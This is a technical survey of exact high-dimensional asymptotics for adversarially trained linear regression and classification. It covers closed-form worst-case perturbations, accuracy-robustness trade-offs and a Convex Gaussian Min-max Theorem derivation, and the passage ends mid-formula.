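# Exact high-dimensional asymptotics of adversarially trained linear models

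## Adversarially trained linear models and the proportional limit

Adversarial training fits a prediction model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do limited damage. For each training input, the method finds the worst change up to a given size, and it chooses the model's parameters to keep the loss low on the changed inputs. Engineers use it mostly on deep neural networks, where they have to run experiments to find out how well it worked. For linear models, theorists can calculate the error on clean and perturbed inputs without running the training, provided the number of training samples and the number of input dimensions are both large. They have used these calculations to study questions that first came up in experiments on neural networks, such as whether robustness reduces accuracy and whether more data prevents this loss.

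Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make image classifiers fail on inputs almost identical to ones they get right. Many researchers had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a linear model has d weights of average magnitude m, and an adversary can change every input coordinate by up to ε, the prediction can change by as much as εmd, which grows with d even when ε and m are fixed. They demonstrated this with a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. The error rose to 99% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.25.

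For example, weights θ = (1, −2, 1) and an input x = (1, 0.5, 2) give a prediction x·θ of 2. An adversary who can change each coordinate by up to 0.1 and wants to lower the prediction subtracts 0.1 where the weight is positive and adds 0.1 where it is negative. The input becomes (0.9, 0.6, 1.9) and the prediction falls to 1.6. The shift of 0.4 is the budget, 0.1, times the sum of the absolute weights, 4. If the true response is 3, the squared error rises from 1 to 1.96.

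### The min-max objective and the two risks

Let the training set hold n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), with each input xᵢ in d dimensions, and write Δ for a perturbation. Adversarial training of a linear model solves

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max { L(yᵢ, (xᵢ + Δᵢ)·θ) : ‖Δᵢ‖ ≤ ε_train }.

The adversary solves the inner maximization, and the modeller solves the outer minimization. L is a loss function, ε_train is the perturbation budget in training, and the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the perturbation. The two common choices are the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) and the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any one coordinate).

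Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence of deep networks in this form and traced such robust optimization problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In a network the inner problem is not concave, so a search can stop at a local maximum. They approximated the worst case by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss and then moves back into the allowed set. For individual test images they started the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient methods will not find much larger losses, but they acknowledged that it does not rule out isolated maxima with far larger ones.

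The fitted model's standard risk is its expected loss on a fresh, unperturbed input. Its robust risk, often called adversarial risk, is its expected loss when each fresh input receives its worst perturbation within a budget ε_test, which need not equal ε_train. In classification, the test loss is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the two risks are the standard error and the robust error. Robust error minus standard error is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly when clean but incorrectly after an allowed perturbation.

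### The worst perturbation in closed form

For a linear model, the inner maximum can be computed without a search. A perturbation Δ affects the prediction only through Δ·θ, and Hölder's inequality gives |Δ·θ| ≤ ‖Δ‖ ‖θ‖∗. The dual norm ‖θ‖∗ is the largest shift in the prediction that a perturbation of size one can cause. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute weights, as in the example above, while ℓ2 is its own dual. Some perturbation always attains the bound. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it is ε times the sign of each weight, and under an ℓ2 budget, it is a step of length ε along θ.

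Now take the squared loss and call the clean residual e = y − x·θ. The adversary can subtract from e any number between −ε‖θ‖∗ and ε‖θ‖∗. The square is largest when the shift has full size and pushes e further from zero, which gives

max (y − (x + Δ)·θ)² = (|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖∗)².

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) proves this for every ℓp norm, and *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) states it for norms in general.

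Classification with labels y = ±1 is simpler still. Common losses such as the logistic and hinge losses are decreasing functions ℓ of the margin y x·θ, which is positive when the prediction has the right sign. The adversary therefore always wants the smallest margin, and the worst-case loss is

ℓ(y x·θ − ε‖θ‖∗).

In regression, the direction of the worst-case perturbation depends on the sign of the residual, whereas in classification it depends only on the label, so every input in a class receives the same perturbation.

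Both formulas resemble ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, but here the penalty is inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in logistic regression, this makes the penalty nearly vanish when the model classifies a point with a wide margin, because the loss is almost flat there. A conventional ℓ1 penalty is added to the loss, so it keeps its full effect.

The closed form matters to the theory for two reasons. First, it removes the inner problem and leaves a convex function of θ, so gradient methods can find its minimum and theorists can characterize it. Second, the loss depends on θ only through the predictions x·θ and the single number ‖θ‖∗. If the inputs are Gaussian, the predictions on fresh data are also Gaussian, so a few numbers determine both risks.

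### Data models

The regression results assume a linear response with noise: y = x·θ₀ + w, where θ₀ is the true parameter, the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians, and w is Gaussian noise with variance σ². For a fitted θ, the residual on a fresh input is then Gaussian with variance s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖₂². Averaging the closed form gives

standard risk = s²

robust risk = s² + 2√(2/π) s ε‖θ‖∗ + ε²‖θ‖∗²,

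where ε is ε_test and √(2/π), about 0.80, is the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived these expressions for ℓ2 attacks. (They divide both risks by the dimension, because in their scaling the squared length of θ₀ and the noise variance grow in proportion to it.) Suppose that σ and the length of θ₀ both equal 1. A model that has learned θ₀ perfectly has standard risk 1 and, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust risk 2.05.

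For classification there are two models in use. In the Gaussian mixture, inputs of class +1 scatter around a mean μ and inputs of class −1 around −μ, both with covariance Σ. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, give the accuracies for any ℓp attack. Restated as errors, with Φ for the standard Gaussian distribution function, they are

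standard error = Φ(−μ·θ / ‖Σ^½ θ‖₂)

robust error = Φ(−(μ·θ − ε‖θ‖∗) / ‖Σ^½ θ‖₂).

When Σ is the identity, the mean μ has length 1 and θ points along μ, the standard error is 15.9%. The adversarial error under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 30.9%.

The alternative model draws the inputs from one Gaussian and labels them with a true linear rule. The label y is the sign of x·θ₀, usually with noise that sometimes flips the label of points near the boundary. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) covers both this model and the mixture. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses the linear rule and allows attacks that are stronger in some directions than in others.

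Under the linear rule without label noise, θ₀ classifies every unperturbed input correctly. Its robust error at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is still 38%, because 38% of standard Gaussian inputs lie within 0.5 of its boundary. No other linear classifier through the origin does better, since each has the same share of inputs that close to its own boundary, and each of those inputs is either already misclassified or can be pushed across the boundary. In some of these errors, the perturbation moved the input across the true boundary, so the classifier was, in a sense, right to change its answer. They still count as errors because robust error compares the prediction with the label of the unperturbed input.

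### Fixed dimension and fixed ratio

These formulas take θ as given. It is difficult to determine which θ training produces from n random samples. Classical statistics holds d fixed and lets n grow. The fitted parameters then converge to the best ones for the training objective, and sampling error disappears.

That answer is misleading when d is a sizeable fraction of n, as ordinary least squares shows. With standard Gaussian inputs and n > d + 1, the estimation error adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the standard risk on average. At n = 4,000 and d = 800, this is about a quarter of the noise variance. The addition goes to zero if n grows while d stays at 800, but it remains about a quarter of the noise variance if both are multiplied by a thousand. In that case each coefficient is estimated more accurately, but there are more coefficients whose errors add up.

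Classical theory is less accurate for logistic regression. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated it at those same sizes, which satisfy a common rule of thumb for relying on classical theory (at least five samples per variable). The fitted coefficients were too large by a factor of about 1.5. For variables with no effect, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.75, while the classical formula gives 2.66. Their theory, in which the numbers of samples and variables grow together, predicted both the bias and the spread.

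In the proportional limit, the number of samples n and the number of parameters d both tend to infinity while the sample ratio δ = n/d stays fixed. (Notation varies. Tanner and colleagues write α for this ratio, and Ribeiro and Schön use δ for the perturbation budget.) A linear model with δ below 1 is overparametrized, meaning it has more parameters than samples. The training data are still random in this limit, but the standard and robust risks of the fitted model converge to definite values, which exact asymptotics describe. These values rarely have a simple formula. Taheri and colleagues, for instance, obtain them for ℓ∞ attacks by numerically solving a min-max problem in eight scalar variables. Many of the proofs use the Convex Gaussian Min-max Theorem, which replaces the random data matrix with two random vectors. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026)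 extends exact results to training by stochastic gradient descent.

An upper bound is weaker than an exact limit, though often useful. Ribeiro and Schön show that the robust risk in regression is always between one and two times the sum of the standard risk and ε²‖θ‖∗². This is enough to prove that the robust risk of an accurate model grows without limit whenever ε‖θ‖∗ does. It cannot show whether training with a budget of 0.5 works better than training with 0.4, because the difference may be far smaller than the factor of two. A bound with a loose constant would also miss the changes in one mixture example of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, where standard accuracy falls, rises, then falls again as the ℓ∞ training budget increases.

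The exact results hold only in the limit and for the assumed distribution. At finite size they are approximations, and their accuracy needs checking. Taheri and colleagues checked it in 200 dimensions, averaging 20 runs, and found close agreement.

### How large a budget is

In high dimensions, an ℓ2 perturbation that is small relative to the input can still shift a linear model's prediction substantially. A standard Gaussian input has length close to √d, which is about 100 in 10,000 dimensions, so a perturbation of length ε = 0.5 is about 0.5% of the input's length. The prediction x·θ has standard deviation ‖θ‖₂, and the worst perturbation, which is parallel to θ, shifts it by 0.5‖θ‖₂, or half a standard deviation, whatever the dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, a perturbation of the same length in a random direction would typically shift the prediction by 0.005 standard deviations.

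Under an ℓ∞ budget, the shift is instead ε‖θ‖₁. If θ has Euclidean length 1, its ℓ1 norm ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all weights have equal magnitude. In the equal-magnitude case with d = 10,000, letting each coordinate move by 0.5 shifts the prediction by 50 standard deviations, and no linear model could stay accurate under such an attack. A budget of 0.005 produces the same shift as the ℓ2 attack, half a standard deviation. Taheri and colleagues set the ℓ∞ budget to a constant divided by √d so that the signal and the attack remain of the same order as d grows.

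Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi reach an equivalent rule from the geometry of the mixture. A perturbation of 2μ turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, so they measure the budget as a multiple ε₀ of the norm of μ. By Hölder's inequality, μ·θ cannot exceed ‖μ‖ ‖θ‖∗. Their error formula therefore implies that every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one half once ε₀ reaches 1, so the interesting range is between 0 and 1.

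### What different kinds of evidence can show

Some results assume unlimited data, which amounts to knowing the distribution, and give the lowest robust risk that any linear model can have at each level of standard risk (the Pareto frontier). If the two risks conflict there, the conflict comes from the data distribution and the attack, so collecting more samples will not remove it. Exact theory at a fixed sample ratio describes how close a real training run gets to the frontier. A theorist can vary the attack budget, the sample ratio or the covariance while holding everything else fixed, which is hard to do cleanly in an experiment. The conclusions are proven, but only for the model and distribution in the theorem.

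Simulations test whether the limit describes problems of moderate size and whether the Gaussian assumption matters. Taheri and colleagues report that, in simulations, their predictions also appear to hold for other light-tailed distributions. Real data sets are a harder but less precise test, because the true θ₀ or μ is unknown and often only the shape of a curve can be compared with the predictions.

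Experiments on deep networks depart furthest from the theorems' assumptions, because the inner maximization is approximate, the objective is not convex, and the network learns its own features as it trains. If a network's robust error rises and falls where the linear theory predicts, the linear mechanism could explain it, but something else could produce the same curve. A clear mismatch is easier to interpret, because it means that something missing from the linear model matters.

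## The best possible trade-off with unlimited data

In linear regression, the model with the lowest standard risk differs from the one with the lowest robust risk even under the simplest assumptions, so robustness requires giving up some accuracy even with unlimited data. In classification, there is no such trade-off under the same assumptions, but modest changes to them create one.

### Regression: shrinking the true parameter

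With independent standard Gaussian inputs, the standard risk is s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖₂², as before, and an ℓ2 attack of size ε adds 2√(2/π) s ε‖θ‖₂ + ε²‖θ‖₂² to it. (There is no training here, so ε always means ε_test.)

The true parameter θ₀ minimizes the standard risk, while the two attack terms vanish only at θ = 0. Among all parameters of a given length, the one pointing in the same direction as θ₀ is closest to it and has the lowest standard and adversarial risks. Making θ longer than θ₀ raises both risks. The Pareto frontier therefore consists of shrunken copies of θ₀, aθ₀ with a between 0 and 1.

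Javanmard and colleagues find the amount of shrinkage by minimizing ω times the standard risk plus the robust risk, for every weight ω ≥ 0. Both risks are convex in θ, so this gives the whole frontier. Write A for the ratio s/‖θ‖₂. Setting the gradient to zero gives

(1 + ω + √(2/π) ε/A)(θ − θ₀) + (ε² + √(2/π) εA) θ = 0,

and solving for θ gives

θ = θ₀/(1 + γ), with γ = (ε² + √(2/π) εA) / (1 + ω + √(2/π) ε/A).

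A depends on γ, so the two must be solved for together numerically. The weight ω = 0 gives the lowest robust risk. As ω grows, γ falls to zero and the solution returns to θ₀.

Let σ and the length of θ₀ both equal 1 and let ε be 0.5, the setting in which Javanmard and colleagues plot the frontier. The risk formulas then give these values:

| Length of θ relative to θ₀ | Standard risk | Robust risk |
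| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.65 | 1.12 | 1.78 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The robust risk is lowest when the parameter is about 0.52 times as long as the true parameter θ₀. At that length, the robust risk is 14% lower than at θ₀ and the standard risk is 23% higher. Shrinking further raises both risks, so shorter parameters are not on the frontier. The zero model ignores its input, so an attack has no effect on it and its standard and robust risks are equal. Under this attack, its robust risk is slightly lower than that of θ₀.

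Decreasing the length from 1 to 0.8 achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction in robust risk and adds 0.04 to the standard risk. The remaining third adds another 0.19. The first two-thirds adds less because the standard risk is flat at its minimum. A small step from θ₀ towards zero raises the standard risk by the square of the step, while the robust risk falls in proportion to the step.

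Whether a small budget creates a conflict between the two risks depends on noise. If σ = 0, θ₀ predicts every response exactly, and shrinking it creates errors that an adversary can amplify. In that case, θ₀ is optimal for both risks as long as ε is below √(2/π), about 0.80. With any noise, every positive budget creates a conflict. When the noise is as strong as the signal, as in the table, and ε exceeds about 0.89, the zero model is the most robust linear model.

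### Classification: only the direction matters

Now take the Gaussian mixture with equally common classes and identity covariance, again under an ℓ2 attack. Let c be the cosine of the angle between θ and the class mean μ. The error formulas reduce to

standard accuracy = Φ(c‖μ‖₂)

robust accuracy = Φ(c‖μ‖₂ − ε).

Standard and robust accuracy both rise with c, so the classifier that points along μ is best for both, whatever the budget. In the earlier example, with μ of length 1 and ε = 0.5, turning the classifier away from μ until c falls to 0.8 raises the standard error from 15.9% to 21.2% and the robust error from 30.9% to 38.2%.

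The length of θ doesn't matter here. Doubling θ doubles both the score x·θ and the distance an attack can shift it, so the same attacks succeed. In regression, halving θ halves the effect of an attack, but it also leaves the predictions too close to zero, because x·θ has to match a number. In the regression example, θ₀ gave the best direction for both risks, so the whole trade-off was over length.

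A nonlinear classifier would not improve the trade-off. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any classifier on this mixture, some linear classifier pointing along μ has standard and robust risks that are no higher. The proof starts with the region where the classifier gets a class wrong. An attack adds every point within ε of this region. Among all regions with the same Gaussian probability, half-spaces grow the least (Gaussian isoperimetry), so replacing each error region with a half-space of equal probability cannot raise the robust risk. The proof then uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the standard result on optimal tests between two distributions, to show that the two half-spaces can be made into a single classifier.

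### Where classification does have a conflict

For other attacks and covariances, an adversary who uses one fixed shift z gives a lower bound on the robust error. This adversary subtracts z from every input in the positive class and adds it to every input in the negative class, which moves the means to μ − z and −(μ − z). The bound is the lowest ordinary error that any classifier can achieve on these shifted classes. The adversary's best choice is the allowed z that brings the classes closest together, measured relative to the covariance Σ.

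Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that a linear classifier attains this bound for any Σ and for any convex, symmetric set of perturbations, provided the classes are balanced. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate the solution as

θ = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), with robust error Φ(−√((μ − z)·Σ⁻¹(μ − z))),

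where z minimizes the expression under the square root. This is simply the ordinary optimal classifier for the shifted means. If the attack measures distance in the same way as the covariance does, the best z is parallel to μ and one classifier is optimal at every budget. Otherwise the best direction generally changes as ε grows, and accuracy conflicts with robustness.

An ℓ∞ attack on data with identity covariance is an example of such a mismatch. The adversary can cancel up to ε of the mean in every coordinate, so the most robust classifier ignores features whose mean is at or below ε and reduces the other weights by ε. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and a hundred others have mean 0.1. The most accurate classifier uses all of them and has a standard error of 7.9%, but its robust error at ε = 0.1 is 26.2%. The most robust classifier uses only the strong feature and has a standard error of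 15.9% and a robust error of 18.4%. The weak features are therefore useful on clean data but not robust. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that such features arise because people choose the attack norm, which need not fit the geometry of the data.

How the signal is spread across features can also determine whether robust classification is possible. Dan and colleagues compare two means of length 6 under an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d. In both cases the lowest standard error is about one in a billion. If a single coordinate carries the whole mean, the attack reduces it by only 6/√d, and the robust error stays tiny in high dimensions. If the mean is spread evenly, every coordinate equals the budget, so the adversary can make the two classes identical and no classifier does better than chance.

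Unequal feature variances cause a conflict between standard and robust accuracy under an ℓ2 attack. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a second, independent feature has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The two are equally informative, so the most accurate classifier gives the second feature ten times the weight to make up for its smaller scale. Its standard error is 7.9%. But an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move the second feature by five standard deviations, which raises this classifier's error to 98.4%. The most robust classifier gives the second feature about a fifth of the weight of the first, and has a standard error of 15.4% and a robust error of 30.5%. This difference in vulnerability between features is one reason to consider defences that protect some features more than others.

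Class imbalance creates a conflict between accuracy and robustness even with identity covariance and an ℓ2 attack. The best direction is still μ, but the classifier now needs a threshold, and it predicts the positive class when x·μ exceeds it. If the positive class has frequency π, the most accurate threshold is ½ ln((1 − π)/π). Dobriban and colleagues showed that for budgets below ‖μ‖₂, the most robust threshold is this value divided by 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂. The attack effectively brings the classes closer together, so an input provides less information about its class and the class frequencies matter more.

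Their example has a mean of length 1, a positive class of 20% and a budget of 0.5, which doubles the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39. According to their formulas, the robust error falls from 20.8% to 18.6% and the standard error rises from 11.2% to 13.7%. Always predicting the larger class gives an error of 20% with or without an attack, so, as in the regression example, the rule that is most accurate on clean inputs does worse under attack than a rule that ignores its input. The averages do not show that the robust threshold raises the error on clean inputs within the smaller class from 38% to 65%.

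With three classes, the best classifier against an adversary may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes along a line. If the region for the middle class is no wider than 2ε, an adversary can push every input in it across an edge, so the region only causes errors. The best classifier therefore either makes the region wider than 2ε or drops it, and a slight change in class frequencies can change which option is better. They prove this for classifiers that divide the line into one interval per class. They conjecture that no other classifier does better, but have proved it only when the middle class is sufficiently rare.

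### General norms and covariances in regression

In regression, a general covariance changes the shape of the shrinkage. The standard risk becomes s² = σ² + (θ − θ₀)·Σ(θ − θ₀). Under an ℓ2 attack, both risks still rise with s when the length of θ is fixed, so every parameter on the frontier minimizes s for its length. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length, solves the same problem, and the solution is

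θ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ₀

for some λ ≥ 0. Along a principal direction in which the inputs have variance v, this multiplies the coefficient by v/(v + λ), so the low-variance directions shrink most. When Σ is the identity, all directions shrink equally and λ is the γ from before. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, credit Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2021) with showing that the ℓ2-robust optimum is a ridge solution. The λ in that result depends on ε, θ₀ and Σ through an equation that has to be solved numerically.

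Dohmatob and Scetbon give an explicit λ and cover every attack norm, but their solution is approximate. They replace the robust risk with the simpler expression s² + ε²‖θ‖∗², which Ribeiro and Schön used to bound it. For Gaussian data, the upper factor of two in that bound tightens to 1 + √(2/π), or about 1.8. For an ℓ2 attack, the ridge solution with λ = ε² minimizes the simpler expression, so its robust risk is within a factor of 1.8 of the lowest possible. For other attacks, the squared dual norm replaces the ridge penalty. In the worked example, λ = 0.25 shrinks θ₀ to 0.8 of its length, and the robust risk of 1.85 is 5% above the minimum.

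Dohmatob and Scetbon also ask how robust a model can be if it must stay accurate. Let t be the excess standard risk, s² − σ², as a share of the signal variance θ₀·Σθ₀, so the true parameter has t = 0 and the zero model has t = 1. The threshold is the value of t for the estimator with λ = ε². If the allowed t is at least this large, a model can meet the accuracy requirement and have a robust risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible, which they call a free lunch. If the allowed t is smaller, the best choice, up to a constant factor, is a smaller λ that exactly meets the accuracy requirement, and the robust risk may be much higher.

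In the worked example, the threshold is t = 0.04, which corresponds to a standard risk of 1.04. A small trade-off remains there, because the robust risk on the exact frontier falls from 1.85 to 1.76 as the standard risk rises from 1.04 to 1.23. Even θ₀ has a robust risk only 17% above the minimum, so an analysis that ignores constant factors would find no trade-off in this example. The theory is more useful in problems where robust risks differ by orders of magnitude.

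Such problems arise when θ₀ has many small coefficients, or many coefficients on low-variance directions. Suppose the variance of the k-th principal direction decays as k^−β with β > 1, and the squared coefficient of θ₀ along it decays as k^−κ. The later directions add little to the predictions, but their coefficients count fully toward the length of θ₀. If κ is greater than 1, the squared coefficients have a finite sum, and θ₀ is close to optimally robust. If κ is at most 1, the length of θ₀ grows without limit as the dimension increases, and an accurate model cannot be robust.

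For β = 2 and κ = 0, the best robust risk at excess t is of the order of σ² + t + ε²/t. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, this is about 0.02 above the noise for an excess of 1% and about 1 above it for an excess of 0.01%. In simulations with 10,000 dimensions, Dohmatob and Scetbon found the predicted change at κ = 1. As the sample grew, the robust risk of ordinary least squares approached that of θ₀, which was close to the best possible for κ above 1 and far from it for κ below 1.

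An ℓ∞ attack can have the same effect even when all features have equal variance. Dohmatob and Scetbon take identity covariance and let the k-th coefficient of θ₀ be 1/k. The sum of the coefficients grows like log d, so a budget of about 1/log d is enough to make θ₀ fail. In a million dimensions with no noise, a budget of 0.072 gives θ₀ a robust risk of 1.09. Keeping the first 100 coefficients and setting the rest to zero raises the standard risk by only 0.01 and lowers the robust risk to 0.21.

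They also apply the power-law result to kernel regression on two image data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Earlier work estimated κ at 0.04 and 0.16 respectively, which would make a trade-off unavoidable. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it is incomplete because the theorem allows an adversary to perturb the features that the kernel computes, whereas an attack on an image changes its pixels. Small changes to the pixels may not be able to produce every small change to the features.

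### What these calculations leave out

The regression frontier limits only algorithms that output a linear model. Dobriban and colleagues' result for two classes covers all classifiers, but both results assume Gaussian data.

Bhagoji and colleagues derived a bound without this assumption. If two images from different classes are within 2ε of each other, an adversary can turn both into the same image, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The largest number of such pairs with no image in common determines the lowest possible robust error on a data set. They computed this minimum for 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarially trained networks had errors above the minimum, and the gap widened as the attack budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. The gap could come from the network's architecture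 or from imperfect optimization.

In calculations with unlimited data, shrinkage also can only reduce accuracy. With a limited sample, the fitted parameter contains sampling error, and shrinking it can lower the standard risk as well, which is why statisticians use ridge regression even without an adversary. The frontier therefore cannot show whether adversarial training helps or harms accuracy at a given sample size, or which training budget to use. Javanmard and colleagues show that the algorithmic trade-off curve of adversarial training approaches the frontier as the sample ratio grows, but finding the gap at a sample ratio of 2 requires a separate calculation.

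For classification, Dan and colleagues bound this distance for a different method, which estimates μ and Σ from the sample and puts the estimates into the formula for the optimal classifier. Its robust error exceeds the minimum by a term of order d/n times a factor that shrinks rapidly as the classes become easier to separate under attack. No method can do much better in the worst case. In the proportional limit this excess need not vanish, and the bound does not give its exact size.

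## How the exact errors are derived when data and dimension grow together

In the proportional limit, the risk of an adversarially trained model stays above the frontier by a definite amount. This amount is hard to calculate because the fitted parameter θ depends on the whole training set, including an n × d matrix X of random inputs. But the two risks depend only on a few summary statistics, such as the length of θ and its distance from θ₀. Theorists have two main ways to find the limits of these statistics without computing θ. The Convex Gaussian Min-max Theorem (CGMT) replaces the training problem with a simpler optimization problem. Approximate message passing is an algorithm that solves the original problem, and a few numbers describe its behaviour at every step.

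### The Convex Gaussian Min-max Theorem

The CGMT applies when training can be written as a min-max problem in which the data matrix X appears only in a product u·Xz. Here z is the parameter error, with d entries, and u has n entries, one per training sample. The theorem replaces the nd random entries of X with two random vectors, one with n entries and one with d. In the limit, the simpler problem has the same optimal value, and its solution has the same norm.

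To state this precisely, let the entries of X be independent standard Gaussians, and let g and h be independent standard Gaussian vectors with n and d entries. The primary problem is

min over z, max over u: u·Xz + ψ(z, u)

and the auxiliary problem is

min over z, max over u: ‖z‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·z + ψ(z, u).

All lengths are Euclidean, z and u range over bounded convex sets, and ψ is convex in z and concave in u. If the optimal value of the auxiliary problem converges to a constant, the optimal value of the primary problem converges to the same constant. Javanmard and colleagues use the version of this result that Christos Thrampoulidis, Samet Oymak and Babak Hassibi proved in 2015, which extends a 1988 inequality by Yehoram Gordon.

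Gordon's inequality compares random functions through their covariances. Add a term κ‖z‖‖u‖ to the primary objective, where κ is one more standard Gaussian number. The random parts of the two objectives then have the same variance at every point. Between two points (z, u) and (z′, u′), the covariance in the primary problem is larger by

(‖z‖‖z′‖ − z·z′)(‖u‖‖u′‖ − u·u′),

which is never negative and is zero when z = z′. The primary objective therefore varies less independently from one z to another, so a minimum over z is less likely to find an unusually low value. Since κ is negative half the time, removing it costs a factor of two: the primary value falls below a number c with at most twice the probability that the auxiliary value is at or below c.

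The argument so far does not use convexity, and it shows only that the primary value is unlikely to be much lower than the auxiliary value. Convexity lets us exchange the minimum and the maximum in the primary problem. Applying Gordon's inequality to the exchanged problem then shows that the primary value is also unlikely to be much higher than the auxiliary value.

The same reasoning gives the length of the primary solution. Suppose the auxiliary solution has length close to a∗, and excluding lengths near a∗ raises the auxiliary value by a fixed amount. By Gordon's inequality, excluding them raises the primary value too, so the primary solution must also have length close to a∗.

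### Least squares as a worked example

Ordinary least squares minimizes the length of the residual vector w − Xz, where w holds the noise in the n responses and z = θ − θ₀. The length of a vector is its largest inner product with any vector of length at most one. Least squares therefore solves the primary problem

min over z, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1: u·Xz − u·w,

and the auxiliary problem is

min over z, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1: ‖z‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·z − u·w.

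Fix the length of z at a. The best u of length one points along ag − w, which gives ‖ag − w‖ + h·z. The best z of length a points away from h, which makes h·z equal to −a‖h‖. The entries of ag − w are independent Gaussians with variance a² + σ², so ‖ag − w‖ is close to √n √(a² + σ²), while ‖h‖ is close to √d. After division by √d, the whole training problem has become the minimization of

√δ √(a² + σ²) − a

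over a single number. The square-root term is the length the residual vector would have if z had been fixed before anyone saw the data. The −a comes from choosing the direction of z afterwards so that it fits the noise.

Setting the derivative to zero gives δa² = a² + σ², and so

a² = σ²/(δ − 1).

At δ = 2 with σ = 1, the parameter error is a = 1 and the standard risk σ² + a² is 2. The classical formula for the average estimation error, σ²d/(n − d − 1), also tends to 1. The minimum value, σ√(δ − 1), is the length of the training residual vector divided by √d, so the mean squared residual at δ = 2 is 0.5 on the training data, compared with 2 on fresh data.

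When δ is below 1, the expression is negative for large a. A length cannot be negative, so the best u and the optimal value are then both zero. So many parameters fit the training data perfectly, and the problem does not select one of them. The regression theorem of Javanmard and colleagues therefore requires either δ > 1 or a positive training budget.

### Adversarial regression in four steps

Javanmard and colleagues follow the same route for a positive ℓ2 budget ε (here ε_train). They first solve the inner maximization, which gives the closed form from the first section. With v for the vector of residuals, the total loss is

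Σᵢ (|vᵢ| + ε‖θ‖)² = ‖v‖² + 2ε‖θ‖ Σᵢ|vᵢ| + nε²‖θ‖².

The next step turns training into a min-max problem. They let v vary freely, impose the constraint v = w − Xz, and give each training sample a multiplier uᵢ that enforces it. Training becomes

min over z and v, max over u: (1/√d) u·(Xz − w + v) + (1/2d) Σᵢ (|vᵢ| + ε‖θ₀ + z‖)².

After removing one maximization, the proof adds another so that X appears only in the term u·Xz, as the CGMT requires. The theorem also needs bounded sets, so the proof restricts z and u to balls large enough not to affect the limiting solution.

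The third step replaces u·Xz with ‖z‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·z, which gives the auxiliary problem. The last step reduces this problem to a few scalars. This is much harder than in least squares because the product of ‖θ‖ and Σᵢ|vᵢ| makes the best residuals and the best ‖θ‖ depend on each other. An ordinary ridge penalty is added to the squared residuals, so one can minimize over the residuals without knowing θ.

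They separate the two with a convex conjugate, which describes the loss through its slopes. For fixed residuals, the loss is a convex function of z, so it is the largest of all the linear functions that lie below it. A vector q holds the slope of such a function. Once the length of q is fixed, its best direction has an explicit formula. They also replace lengths with squared lengths, using the identity

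‖x‖ = min over τ > 0: ‖x‖²/(2τ) + τ/2.

Squared lengths are sums over coordinates, so averages of many random terms settle to constants. Five scalars remain. The table gives their values at δ = 2 when σ and the length of θ₀ both equal 1, from a numerical solution of the limiting equations. (Javanmard and colleagues write α for a, and this γ is not the shrinkage factor of the previous section.)

| Scalar | What it tracks | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
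| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | Distance between the fitted parameter and θ₀ | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| β | Length of u; without an attack, the length of the training residual vector over √d | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| γ | Length of q, the rate at which the objective rises with ‖θ‖ when the residuals are held fixed | 0 | 1.03 |
| τ_g | How far fitting moves the training residuals from what they would be on fresh data | 1.00 | 0.51 |
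| τ_h | Combined length of the sampling noise βh/√d and the slope q | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The scalars solve a min-max problem with objective

R + βτ_g/2 − a(γ² + β²)/(2τ_h) − aτ_h/2 + γ√(‖θ₀‖² + a²β²/τ_h²),

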